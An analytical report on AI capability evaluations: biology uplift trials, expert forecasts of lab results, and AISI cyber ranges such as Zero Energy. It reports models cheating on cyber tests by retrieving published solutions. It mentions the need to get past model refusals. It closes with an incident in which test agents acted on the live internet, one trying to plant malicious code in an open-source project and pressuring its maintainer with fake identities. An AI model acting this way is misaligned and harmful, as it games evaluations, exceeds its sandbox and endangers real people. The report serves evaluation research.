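Chan and colleagues suggest that people with some university training in biology may gain more from models than novices do, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. A January 2024 OpenAI study, which tested 50 biology experts with PhDs and 50 students, fits this idea weakly. GPT-4 raised experts' accuracy by 0.88 points out of 10 and students' by 0.25, but Chan and colleagues describe the overall effect as mild at most and not statistically significant. GPT-4 is far behind current models, so the result is now mainly of historical interest.

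Such trials were still rare in July 2025, when the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) listed one for only one of seven AI companies, Anthropic. Anthropic had given groups of eight to ten people up to two days to draft a plan, which the consultancy Deloitte graded.

Anthropic has since run trials with trained biologists and reports them in its system cards, the safety documents it publishes with new models. For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic gave biologists with PhDs, but no background in weapons or defense, 16 hours of working time to write a full protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. The rubric had 96 points and listed 18 critical failures, any one of which would ruin the procedure.

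| Who wrote the protocol | Number | Average critical failures (of 18) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.5 (earlier trial) | 10 | 5.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| Biologists with Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |
| Mythos Preview alone, with extra tools | 5 runs | 4.0 |

Six more biologists had only the internet, and they did significantly worse than the group with Mythos Preview. Nobody produced a complete protocol. The best attempt had two critical failures, and Anthropic had said beforehand that it would consider an average below 1.8 critical failures notable. The biologists with Opus 4.6 also did worse than those with the older Opus 4.5. That could be due to chance, or to the Opus 4.5 group having four days to work their 16 hours while the Opus 4.6 group had three.

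The last two rows extend Zhang and colleagues' finding to people who know biology. Mythos Preview on its own did about as well as a PhD biologist working with it, and its five protocols scored between the 50th and 83rd percentiles of the biologists' scores. The biologists apparently did not get anything out of the model that a good scaffold could not. However, five runs are very few, and the model working alone had tools that may have helped it. The trial also included no generalists, so we can't tell how much worse than the biologists they would have done.

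In a second trial, ten PhD biologists used Mythos Preview to develop scenarios for a biological catastrophe. Outside experts judged that none of the plans was both greatly improved by the model and likely to succeed. More specialized experts, in fields such as virology and biological defense, had explored similar scenarios with the model and consistently produced largely feasible plans.

This doesn't prove that specialists elicit more, because they rated their own scenarios, while independent graders marked the biologists' plans. The specialists could also have filled gaps from their own knowledge, and Anthropic's starting assumption was that experts can already find credible routes to such harms, so a better plan doesn't show that the specialist got more out of the model. Several specialists remarked that the model helped most where they knew least, but one warned that they might just be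 worse at noticing errors outside their own fields.

### Specialist and generalist biologists on the same task

The closest thing to a direct comparison is a defensive exercise about rice. For Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic formed six teams, each pairing a PhD biologist with an elicitation specialist (Anthropic's term is "LLM expert"). Three of the biologists specialized in plant disease, and two of those were world-leading experts on the rice disease or the fungus that causes it. The other three were general microbiologists. Each team had 16 hours to design a way to protect rice against a hypothetical engineered version of the fungus, and independent experts graded the results.

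Two of the three generalist teams beat all three specialist teams on both scientific quality and feasibility. Anthropic suggests that access to the model "nullified the difference in specialist knowledge". That is a strong conclusion to draw from only six teams. If the two kinds of team were equally good, generalists would still take the top two places by chance one time in five.

Anthropic repeated the exercise for Claude Mythos 5.1 with two specialist teams and three generalist teams. This time the specialists scored slightly higher, but the graders couldn't reliably tell which plans were theirs. The best generalist team outscored one of the specialist teams on every measure. The specialists' remaining advantage was catching details. For example, they noticed that several resistance genes acted on connected pathways and would involve a tradeoff, which the model had not pointed out.

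Together, the two exercises make it fairly plausible that a general biologist with good help can nearly match a specialist on a written plan. They don't show that a generalist evaluator could, because every "generalist" had a PhD in a neighboring field and every team had someone whose job was to get the most out of the model. The exercises varied how specialized the biologist was while holding elicitation skill roughly constant, so they don't show how well an institute would do with an elicitation specialist but no biologist, or with a biologist but no elicitation specialist.

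Other results in the same cards suggest that knowledge of the field does help. After chemistry tests in which seven PhD chemists used Mythos 5 and three had only the internet, Anthropic reported that users with more scientific expertise and more skill at elicitation got more from the model. This finding does not separate the two skills, which an institute would most like to tell apart. In the tests of Mythos 5.1, members of Anthropic's own STEM fellowship said they needed their subject knowledge to phrase questions that got useful answers. Users who knew how to challenge the model also caught more of its errors, including quantities that were wrong by a factor of ten or more.

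Expertise in a field doesn't guarantee good elicitation, though. Three chemistry experts rated the help they got from Mythos 5.1 on a scale from 0 to 4. Two gave it a 3, which means it was comparable to consulting a knowledgeable specialist, and the third gave it a 0. They may have worked on scenarios of different difficulty or had different standards, but an institute that had hired only the third chemist would have reported that the model was no better than a textbook.

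All of these trials come from the company that makes the models. *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside review by MCNAIR, encourages Anthropic to scale up its tests with people and to conduct independent risk assessments.

### The comparison nobody has made

No published study seems to have given domain experts and generalist evaluators the same model and the same tasks and measured how much each group got out of it. Zhang and colleagues gave models only to novices. Anthropic gave them only to biologists in its protocol trial, and compared two kinds of biologist in its rice exercise.

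A trial could separate the effect of domain knowledge from that of elicitation skill by comparing four groups: domain experts and generalist evaluators, each with and without an elicitation specialist. All four would have the same model, tools, budget and hours. The researchers would also run the model alone in a good scaffold, since results from both Zhang and colleagues and Anthropic suggest that the model's own score is the one the groups need to beat.

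Graders would need to mark the model's best work in each transcript as well as the final answer. An expert's final answer includes things the expert already knew, which makes the model look more capable than it is. A generalist's final answer may leave out a correct suggestion from the model because the generalist didn't recognize it as correct, which makes the model look less capable. Marking only the final answers would mix these errors up with any real difference in elicitation.

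The trial would also have to be much larger than the rice exercises. Researchers would need about 64 teams in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation, or about 17 in each for a difference of a full standard deviation. Short questions would reduce the number of people needed, because one person can answer dozens of them, but skilled prompting probably matters most on long tasks. Harmless tasks such as protecting a crop or rescuing a failed PCR would do for a first attempt, and researchers could publish the transcripts for others to check.

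## Laboratory trials and the experts who tried to predict them

The experiments in the last section all tested written work. An attacker would also have to carry out the procedures, and a correct protocol may be little use to someone who has never held a pipette. In the summer of 2025, the nonprofit Active Site put 153 beginners in a real laboratory for eight weeks, half with AI models and half without. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* that the models made no significant difference to how many people finished the work, although Zhang and colleagues found that models greatly improved novices' written answers.

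### The Active Site trial

The participants had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. About four in five were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields. Of the participants, 76 were randomly assigned to use only the internet. The other 77 could also use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, without the filters that normally block hazardous biology questions.

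Before the draw, everyone took a four-hour course on using AI models. They then had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. Staff told them what to produce but not how, and they had to choose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The tasks modeled the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence, using safe stand-ins for anything dangerous. The main outcome was whether a person completed all three core tasks. The table adds some figures from Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a plain-language account of the trial.

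| Task | What participants had to do | Internet only | With models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Micropipetting (warm-up) | Measure out tiny volumes of liquid accurately | 78% | 82% |
| Cell culture (core) | Keep human cells alive and growing through three transfers | 55.3% | 68.8% |
| Molecular cloning (core) | Join pieces of DNA into two specified rings, called plasmids | 18% | 16% |
| Virus production (core) | Get human cells to make a harmless virus | 12% | 18% |
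| RNA quantification | Measure how much RNA a sample contains | 7% | 10% |
| All three core tasks | | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The gain in cell culture just missed statistical significance. It was significant among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions (79.7% against 62.5%), but leaving out dropouts can bias a comparison, and Hong and colleagues did not correct for testing several tasks.

The main result depends on only nine people who succeeded, four with models and five without. Two more successes among the model users would have reversed the order. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the groups runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so models might have cut completion to about a quarter or more than doubled it.

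Hong and colleagues had planned for much higher completion rates, 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. They calculate that, at the rates they observed, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. A non-significant result is therefore only weak evidence against a doubling. A reader who started out 30% confident that models double a novice's odds and 70% confident that they have no effect would still be about 22% confident in the doubling after learning only that the result was not significant.

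They combined all five tasks in one statistical model, an analysis they had not planned in advance. It estimates that access to AI multiplies a novice's chance of success at a typical task of this kind by 1.42 (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62). For the core sequence, the estimate is 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35). A modest benefit is therefore more likely than none, though AI access could also slightly reduce success. A fivefold increase looks very unlikely, at least for novices like these using mid-2025 models.

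The people with models also tended to get further before they failed. They were ahead at 21 of 22 recorded steps, and they succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner. An official worried about an attacker who has a year should probably care more about this faster progress than about the final count at eight weeks.

### Where the model users got stuck

The models gave participants usable step-by-step instructions for cell culture. Participants had more trouble with cloning, which required the models to analyze DNA sequences and recommend specific fragments and reagents. The models often recommended the wrong ones. Participants with models first requested materials sooner than the internet group, but the two groups requested the right materials at similar rates. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model.

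Poor elicitation may have been part of the problem. Two in five model users never uploaded an image, though a photograph of a failing experiment might have helped a model diagnose it. But the people who used models most did no better at cell culture. Hong and colleagues suggest that good prompting may take more skill than a four-hour course can teach. They also point out that experts write the questions in most biology tests, using technical terms, whereas a novice may not know what to ask or notice that an answer is wrong. No group in the trial had an elicitation specialist to help with the models, so we can't tell how much difference better prompting would have made.

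The wrong answers mattered more than the first analysis suggested. In November 2026, researchers from SecureBio and the research institute RAND re-examined the records of the cloning task. Before starting bench work, participants had to choose the right DNA fragments from a bank of 17, which takes careful reading of sequences but no manual skill. According to the original coding, 60 of the 77 people with models requested materials, and 56 of them chose the correct fragments. Only 12 finished the task, so it looked as if the other 44 had mostly failed at the hands-on part.

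In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) found that many of the 56 had requested several fragments, only some of which were right. They then checked the laboratory notebooks to see what people had used in their last attempt. Of the 60 people who had requested materials, 27 had used a wrong combination, including the four already marked wrong in the original coding. Another four had the right fragments but used the wrong method. That left 29 people who could have succeeded, and 12 of them (41%) did.

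The 41% is probably too high as an estimate for everyone, because people who chose their fragments correctly may also have been better at lab work. Bad advice from models helps explain why having a model made cloning no easier, but it can't be the reason cloning was hard, since the internet-only group succeeded about as often.

The miscount illustrates what an evaluator needs to know. Anyone could have calculated the first figure from the coding sheet, but finding out that it was misleading took people who knew which fragments fit together and who thought to compare the requests with the notebooks. A generalist could perhaps get help with matching fragments from an AI model today, since Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes. Choosing fragments also has a right answer that software can check, unlike much of laboratory work.

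### Tacit knowledge

Tacit knowledge is skill that people learn by doing and find hard to put into words. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, list several kinds, including muscle memory, expert judgement that could be written down but usually isn't, and know-how spread across a team. They estimate that a beginner can learn techniques such as pipetting and sterile work in days with supervision, or weeks without it, while learning to diagnose failures that no manual covers takes years. They think biosecurity professionals risk relying too heavily on attackers' lack of laboratory experience, because the simplest route to misuse needs only the skills that people learn quickly.

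The trial partly supports them. Using only the internet, more than half of the beginners kept human cells alive through three transfers, a task that Hong and colleagues had expected to be difficult because people usually learn it from a mentor. Far fewer completed the later tasks, but those rates don't reflect difficulty alone. Participants had to make progress in cell culture before they could attempt virus production, and they didn't get the RNA task until session 23 of 39. Active Site also supplied the equipment and materials, which a real attacker would have to find, and a protocol that works in one laboratory often needs adjusting in another.

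Tacit knowledge doesn't show up in a transcript, which is a problem for a generalist evaluator. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, a small pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research center. While designing the study, they noticed that an earlier version of ChatGPT kept telling volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had no red button. The instruction would look sensible on the page, but someone who knew the machine would catch the mistake immediately.

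Other advice is correct but not detailed enough for a beginner. "Transfer the cells once they look healthy" is fine for a reader who knows what healthy cells look like. To judge whether a beginner could act on it, an evaluator needs some idea of the mistakes beginners make, which a correct answer key doesn't include.

In the pilot, ten employees with no laboratory experience tried to make bacteria produce a protein. Five used ChatGPT o1 and the internet, and five used only the internet. Three of the five with ChatGPT succeeded on their first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. If the model made no difference, chance would produce a lead at least that large about one time in four. Experts also helped anyone who got stuck, sometimes by helping them write a prompt, so the successes partly reflect the experts' skill. The results after a second attempt are unclear because the paper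 describes one first-attempt success and one second-attempt success in the internet-only group, but gives that group's total as three of five.

Romero-Severson and colleagues conclude that such studies should focus on how people use models rather than on reaching statistical significance. That is too pessimistic, since a trial with 153 people did narrow the range of plausible effects. But in both studies, the most useful evidence on why models failed to help came from watching people or reading their notebooks.

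### Newer models

No published randomized laboratory trial seems to have tested 2026 models. Rodriguez and colleagues expect such a trial could find greater uplift, partly because the mid-2025 models performed much worse with badly written prompts. If newer models work well even with bad prompts, a novice's lack of skill at elicitation matters less.

The UK's AI Security Institute has reported more positive findings than Active Site. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, experiments have shown that laboratory protocols written by models are feasible to carry out. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reports that non-experts using models were almost five times as likely to write a feasible protocol for recreating a virus as those using only the internet. It also quotes the institute's finding that novices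 "can succeed at hard wet lab tasks" when they have a model.

These results are consistent with Active Site's. A person can write a feasible protocol and still fail to carry it out. Some of Active Site's novices also succeeded at hard tasks without a model, so success with a model shows uplift only if people succeed less often without one.

Manual lab skill may matter less in future. A colleague's note in *When AI outgrows our best scientists*, a post by Donoughe, the departing head of SecureBio's AI group, mentions a check in which a liquid-handling robot assembled DNA by following an AI-written protocol. A trial in which novices do the lab work by hand wouldn't detect that kind of help.

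A repeat of the Active Site trial could be affordable. One of the trial's authors, in a post for METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, puts the cost at $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench. Time is a bigger problem, because the trial took four people more than a year and companies released four frontier models while it was running. The post proposes about two large trials a year, to check whether the quick written tests still track how much models really help people. That only makes sense where a company can tighten its safeguards after release, which it can't do once it has published a model's weights.

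The same post says the main obstacle is finding talented people, especially those who are excellent at operations. Recruiting 153 participants, getting ethics approval and keeping a laboratory running for eight weeks require different skills from virology or prompting.

### What the forecasters expected

Before the results came out, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict how many novices would complete the core tasks. Thirty were superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions on many kinds of questions, 30 were biosecurity experts, and 17 were virologists. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that all three groups overestimated how many novices would succeed, both with and without access to models. The table shows the median forecasts alongside the trial designers' planning figures.

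| | Internet only | With models | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| Trial designers | 18.8% | 40.4% | 2.1 |
| All 77 respondents | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the superforecasters and the virologists.

The statistical support for any ranking of the groups is weak, including the apparent finding that people who know the field are worse at judging AI than people who don't. When Parry and colleagues compared the virologists with everyone else, the p-value was 0.065 for the forecast with models and 0.179 for the forecast without. For superforecasters against all the experts, the values were 0.239 and 0.727. None of these meets the usual standard of 0.05, but the tests don't settle the matter either way, because they compare averages while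 the headline figures are medians. In repeated resampling of the data, the groups kept the same order more than 75% of the time, so the order could still plausibly be due to chance.

Parry and colleagues also scored the respondents on 12 questions with known answers. The top 15 were ten superforecasters, five biosecurity experts and no virologists. If all 77 people had been equally good, the chance of no virologist making the top 15 would have been less than 2%. The cutoff of 15 was arbitrary, but the virologists were probably worse at this kind of forecasting.

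Chance doesn't explain the virologists' error either. Five of the 76 people succeeded, which is compatible with a true completion rate of roughly 3% to 14%, far below the virologists' forecast of 30%.

### What the virologists got wrong

The virologists made the worst forecasts overall but came closest on how much the models would help in relative terms, as the third column of numbers in the table shows. Their medians imply that models would raise completion by a factor of 1.3, while the superforecasters' medians imply a factor of 2.0. The estimate from the pooled analysis is 1.32. In percentage points, the two groups were about equally wrong, with the virologists expecting a gain of 10 and the superforecasters a gain of 8. A ratio of two medians is a crude summary, since it need not match what any one person believed, and the virologists' closeness to 1.32 may be luck. Their largest error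 by far was about novices who had no AI.

Virologists misjudged how hard ordinary laboratory work in their own field is for beginners, which is odd. Perhaps they pictured the students they usually teach, who have a supervisor nearby and a protocol that already works. The trial's designers made a similar error even after consulting experts and running pilots.

Donoughe describes related problems from SecureBio's work with scientists. He writes that, when studied carefully, scientists tend to overestimate their own abilities, how much they agree with each other, and how difficult it would be to write down what they know, though he gives no figures. The last tendency doesn't fit well with the forecasts, because the virologists expected beginners to do well, whereas people who think their knowledge is hard to pass on should expect beginners to do badly.

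In an earlier survey by the same institute, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), researchers asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters about the risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. The median expert estimated the risk at 0.3% a year, or 1.5% if models had gained several capabilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a written troubleshooting test.

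Experts giving an estimate of this kind state what they would believe if models got that good, without predicting when that will happen. Part of the condition was soon close to true. By early 2025, according to METR, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. That isn't the same as matching a top team, and the scenario also included other capabilities. Still, the 77 people in the later survey, who made their first forecasts after o3's result, gave a median of 0.3% for a similar outbreak in 2028. The two surveys had different respondents and slightly different definitions, so their results don't contradict each other, but the similar figures are a reason not to rely on experts' statements about how a test result would change their minds.

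Parry and colleagues remark that benchmark scores have been rising faster than most forecasters' near-term expectations. In 2025, however, forecasters were too optimistic about how novices would do in the laboratory. Neither a general habit of underrating AI nor one of overrating it would explain both errors. A simpler explanation is that forecasters expected good answers on written tests to turn into good laboratory work more readily than they did.

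The respondents changed their estimates of the outbreak risk slightly after seeing the results. Of the 65 who answered a second survey, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. They expected that 7% of novices with models would complete the core tasks if Active Site repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. Both forecasts are close to the 2025 result, and the respondents made them before Rodriguez and colleagues showed how much of the failure at cloning came from errors that newer models no longer make.

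### Forecasting is not the evaluator's whole job

Superforecasters earn that title by predicting well, but nobody had selected these 17 virologists for their ability to put numbers on uncertain events. The virologists' poor predictions are a reason not to treat a virologist's hunch about real-world risk as a measurement. This directly affects how to judge what would still stop a person at the bench, a job that usually goes to domain experts. An institute could ask its biologists to predict the results of small pilots with novices, keep their scores, and give more weight to those who turn out to be right. It could also let superforecasters make the final estimate after the biologists have explained the procedure.

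The surveys didn't measure how good domain experts are at the rest of the work, such as writing tasks, marking answers or finding mistakes in protocols. A person can be excellent at all of these and still be very bad at predicting how many students will finish. The superforecasters made better predictions, but that isn't evidence that they could have found the wrong DNA fragments in a notebook.

Defining success in the trial required that kind of knowledge. Hong and colleagues first set a target for virus production that turned out to be unrealistic, because they could give participants only small volumes of the necessary DNA. They cut the target to a fifth of its original level, to match what their own staff could achieve, before anyone knew which group had produced which samples. A generalist who saw samples miss the original target would have had no obvious reason to suspect that the target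 was unrealistic.

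## Cyber tests: how set-up, budget and specialist skill change the score

Hacking tests are much easier to score than biology tests. In a capture-the-flag challenge, testers hide a short string of text, the flag, where a model should be able to reach it only by breaking in, and the model passes if it returns that string. On a cyber range, software can check whether the model has taken control of a chosen machine. Nobody has to judge whether a written plan would work, and a generalist can run the same check on every new model. Cyber testing should therefore be the area where generalists are most able to work without specialists.

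However, a flag shows only that the model obtained the string, not how. In July 2026, AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A model with internet access might, for example, find a published solution, and the scoring software would record a success even though the model hadn't used the skill being tested.

Failures can also be hard to interpret. A self-checking test gives zero to a model that never got started and to one that stopped one step short. Range builders can divide an attack into steps and count how many the model completes, but choosing the steps takes someone who knows how real intrusions unfold. The count may also be wrong if the model finds a route the builders didn't foresee, and a specialist then has to read the transcript to work out how far it got.

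### Bigger budgets and better scaffolds

AISI tested seven models on two custom-built ranges for a study published in March 2026, *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*. The larger range simulated an attack on a company network in 32 steps, which would take a human expert an estimated 14 hours. AISI measured budgets in tokens, the fragments of text a model reads and writes. With 10 million tokens, GPT-4o (released in 2024) completed 1.7 steps on average, and Claude Opus 4.6 (released in February 2026) completed 9.8. Raising the budget to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%. The best single run reached step 22.

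Performance rose roughly with the logarithm of the budget, so each doubling added about the same amount. A tenfold increase is about 3.3 doublings, so each doubling added up to 18% of what the model had achieved with 10 million tokens. Performance was still rising at the largest budget, so testers had no plateau to treat as the model's full ability. They have to pick a budget, which should depend on how much money the imagined attacker has.

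This kind of elicitation takes almost no skill, because anyone who can pay for more tokens gets the improvement. A generalist could close part of the elicitation gap by raising the token cap in a settings file, but would first have to know that the cap matters. A later AISI study found that raising the caps also changes how fast frontier models appear to improve. An institute that kept the same small token budget for years could therefore misjudge the rate of progress as well as the latest model's capabilities.

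Improving a scaffold takes more skill, at least in principle. *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (2024), by Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies the offensive capabilities of AI, reports 95% on InterCode-CTF, a set of high-school-level challenges. Earlier teams had reported 29% and 72%. Palisade used only prompting, ordinary tools and several attempts at each challenge, so its advantage did not come from an elaborate scaffold. But the teams used different models, which must account for some of the improvement. The Naptime result is easier to interpret because the model stayed the same.

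An institute without elicitation specialists could try paying outside developers to do this work. In *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (2025), Petrov and Volkov of Palisade describe two public hacking competitions with a track for AI teams. Outside developers competed for $7,500 in total prize money and entered AI agents that ranked in the top 5% of about 400 teams in one competition and the top 10% of about 8,000 in the other. Petrov and Volkov estimate that the agents could reliably solve challenges that take a typical human participant up to an hour. They recommend "elicitation bounties" as a complement to an institute's own work.

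The results show that outsiders can get strong performance out of models for very little money, but not that they do it better than an institute's own staff, because no in-house team tried the same challenges with the same models. The competitions also relied on flags, so a sponsor could pay whoever returned the right string without understanding how they got it. A sponsor of a biology bounty would need biologists to decide who had won. And a government can hardly give strangers an unreleased model with its safeguards off. AISI seems to have seen some promise in bounties, since it launched its own for new tests and scaffolds in November 2024.

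The AI Security Institute (AISI) has also tried to write down what its elicitation specialists know. It spent two months standardizing how its teams run elicitation experiments, and in July 2025 it published a structured protocol that covers cyber along with other risks. Researchers record techniques that failed as well as those that worked, so that colleagues don't waste time retrying the failures. A careful generalist could follow most of this. But AISI describes current methods as "poorly transferable across models and tasks", and it treats the more intuitive parts of the checklist as norms that a working group keeps revising. Someone still has to notice when a prompt that helped last year's model does nothing for this year's. AISI's account of the protocol gives no before-and-after scores, so it isn't clear how much the checklist improves results.

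### AISI's hardest range

On December 1, 2026, AISI published results from Zero Energy, a simulated network belonging to a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. Unlike earlier AISI ranges, which contained a weak path for models to find, Zero Energy had no planted way in and followed many of the practices that security professionals recommend. The network took five months to design, build and secure, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). SpecterOps, a US security company, helped AISI, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK's cyber defense agency, reviewed the design.

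AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) attributes GPT-6 Astra's missing run to an unrelated infrastructure problem. Twelve successes out of 12 are compatible with a true success rate as low as 78% (at 95% confidence), so neither model is certain to succeed next time. AISI says the results support OpenAI's view that both models have reached its "Critical" threshold for cyber capability.

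The median GPT-6.2 Astra run took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168. The fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. If token use was proportional to cost, even that run used about 22 million tokens. So if AISI had capped each run at 10 million tokens, the smaller budget in its March study, all 12 would probably have failed. A model told that its budget was small might have used fewer tokens, but probably not few enough to change the result.

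Zorz (2026) notes in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that AISI spends much of its technical report on caveats. The table lists the main ones and how each probably affected the score.

| Condition | Probable effect |
| --- | --- |
| The models' cyber safeguards were off | Higher score than a member of the public would get |
| Machines had automated protection, but no people or AI systems responded to the attack | Higher score than against a network with active defenders |
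| One set of Windows protections was off because it worked badly in the simulation | Higher score, if those protections would have blocked the models' routes |
| The software lacked the latest security updates | Higher score than against a fully updated network |
| The network was small, with no cloud services, real users or leftover old systems | Unclear, because there were fewer weak points than usual but also fewer kinds of defense |
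| The models received the objective and nothing else | Lower score than a skilled human could get by steering them |
| A set-up error gave the models extra starting access | Higher score than the design intended |

A generalist could copy the left column from AISI's report, but filling in the right column takes someone who has defended company networks and knows, for example, what the missing Windows protections normally prevent. AISI points out that a network with no cloud services is unusual today, so a typical company may not learn much about its own exposure even from a well-defended range.

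The safeguards caveat may matter less than it seems. AISI estimated in mid-2026 that the best open-weight models matched the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier. GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November 2026, so if the gap stays the same, a model with similar hacking ability could be free to download between March and June 2027, and users could try to remove any safeguards it had.

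The word "hardened" can also mislead. Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking abilities, reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model averaged 100% on the company's own challenges in network attack and in finding and exploiting software flaws, but only 52% in avoiding detection. Irregular concluded that the model's capabilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". AISI, however, found that the same model broke into a hardened network in all 11 finished runs.

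Both findings can be right, because the two organizations used different targets and possibly different budgets. A weakness at avoiding detection would also barely lower a model's score on Zero Energy, where no security team was watching. But an official who saw only one of the two headlines could be misled. Deciding which target is more like a hospital's or power company's network requires someone who has worked on such networks.

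### The router error

The extra starting access came from a misconfigured router in the range. A model should have had to break into the outward-facing machines before it could reach the protected systems behind them, but the mistake let it reach some of those systems without doing so.

The problem was not visible in the score, because each run ended with the model in control of its target, just as in a valid success. To notice the error, someone had to compare the route a model took with the routes the design allowed, which takes a network engineer or a patient generalist with a very clear diagram. A tester could also check before the first run which machines can connect to which, but a routine check might well have missed this mistake, because the access opened up only if the model did something that ordinary software doesn't do.

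The mistake was still there when testing began, even though specialists had helped build the range and the NCSC had helped review its security architecture. Hiring experts makes such errors less likely and makes it more likely that someone will eventually understand them, but evaluators still need to read what happened in the runs.

Interpreting the error is harder than finding it, because its effect depends on how difficult the skipped stage would have been. The result hardly changes if breaking into the outer machines is routine for a model this capable, but it could be badly inflated if they were the best-defended part of the network. A penetration tester can give an informed guess, though the virologists' forecasts in the last section are a warning about relying on such guesses. Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote of Zero Energy that "We expected this range to hold for a lot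 longer."

Fixing the router and running the test again would give a better answer. At the median cost, 12 more runs of GPT-6.2 Astra would use about $2,000 in tokens, very little compared with five months of specialist work on the range.

The comparison between models is probably more reliable than the absolute result. If GPT-5.6 Sol faced the same faulty router, as seems likely, it failed despite the extra access. In that case, the error didn't make the range easy, and the newer models really were much better at it. It is still uncertain whether the newer models could have broken into the network as AISI designed it.

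Real networks are full of mistakes that nobody planted, and finding one is much of what an attacker does. So the error arguably counts little against the models, and there is good reason not to call the runs cheating. But because the models could go around the outer defenses, a company can learn little from these runs about whether its own would hold.

### Whether stronger models need less skilled testers

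The models on Zero Energy got only an objective. Zorz reports that they formed hypotheses, designed experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges. Much of a scaffold's purpose is to provide that kind of structure. If the model provides its own, a generalist with a simple set-up might get nearly as much out of it as an elicitation specialist would.

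Palisade reached 95% on InterCode-CTF with a plain design, and larger budgets improved results in AISI's March study without requiring technical sophistication from the person running the model.

The Zero Energy result is weaker support than it looks, though, because better elicitation can't raise the success rate of a model that succeeds in every run. Any remaining effect of set-up would show in the failed runs, which were GPT-5.6 Sol's. AISI has not reported whether a better scaffold or human steering would have let Sol succeed. If so, Sol's failures were false negatives, and an institute that had tested only Sol would have underestimated the danger.

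AISI says that better scaffolding, larger budgets or human guidance could improve its results. It did not test uplift, meaning how much the models could help a human attacker. The Princeton team's CORE-Bench scores show that even a model as strong as Claude Opus 4.5 could depend heavily on its scaffold. CORE-Bench isn't a hacking test, and newer models may be less sensitive to scaffolding, but there seems to be no public comparison of scaffolds using the latest models on a hard cyber range.

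AISI also needed less specialist skill because, as a trusted tester, it could run the models with their cyber safeguards off. An institute without that access would need a specialist to find a way past the models' refusals.

Stronger models probably reduce the skill needed to demonstrate any particular capability. GPT-6.2 Astra, for example, needs less help with a weakly defended network than older models did. But governments mostly want to know about tasks that the newest models can barely do or narrowly fail, and set-up can affect those results the most. The tests also have to get harder as models improve. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, AISI's simulation of an attack on a small, weakly defended company network. By November, AISI needed a harder test, Zero Energy, to tell models apart, and two models have now solved that too. The scarce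 skill may therefore be shifting from writing prompts to building test networks.

Evaluators can buy some of that skill. SpecterOps' *Cyber Ranges for AI* advertises dozens of ready-made scenarios and full management of the ranges, so that a customer's team can concentrate on results. This would suit a small institute staffed by generalists, but the institute would still need someone, ideally independent of the seller, who could tell whether a ready-made network resembled the ones it was worried about.

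An institute could test how much elicitation skill still matters by giving two teams a fortnight with GPT-5.6 Sol on the Zero Energy range. One team would be elicitation specialists, and the other would be generalists with a standard scaffold and the same token budget. If both teams failed, that would suggest set-up makes little difference on this range. If only the specialists succeeded, simple set-ups would not be enough for testing the models that matter most, those close to a threshold.

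### Keeping the test inside the test

In July 2026, AISI tested seven models in 122 runs as part of a routine comparison between a new cyber range and an existing one. On July 28, its security team noticed unusual data leaving one of the test systems. Staff then found that in 10 of the runs, an AI agent had acted against real people or organizations on the live internet, with 19 such actions in all (AISI, *Incident Report*, 2026).

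In the most serious case, an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project and created fake identities to pressure a maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. AISI has found no resulting harm, but says that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided through human vigilance rather than a technical barrier.

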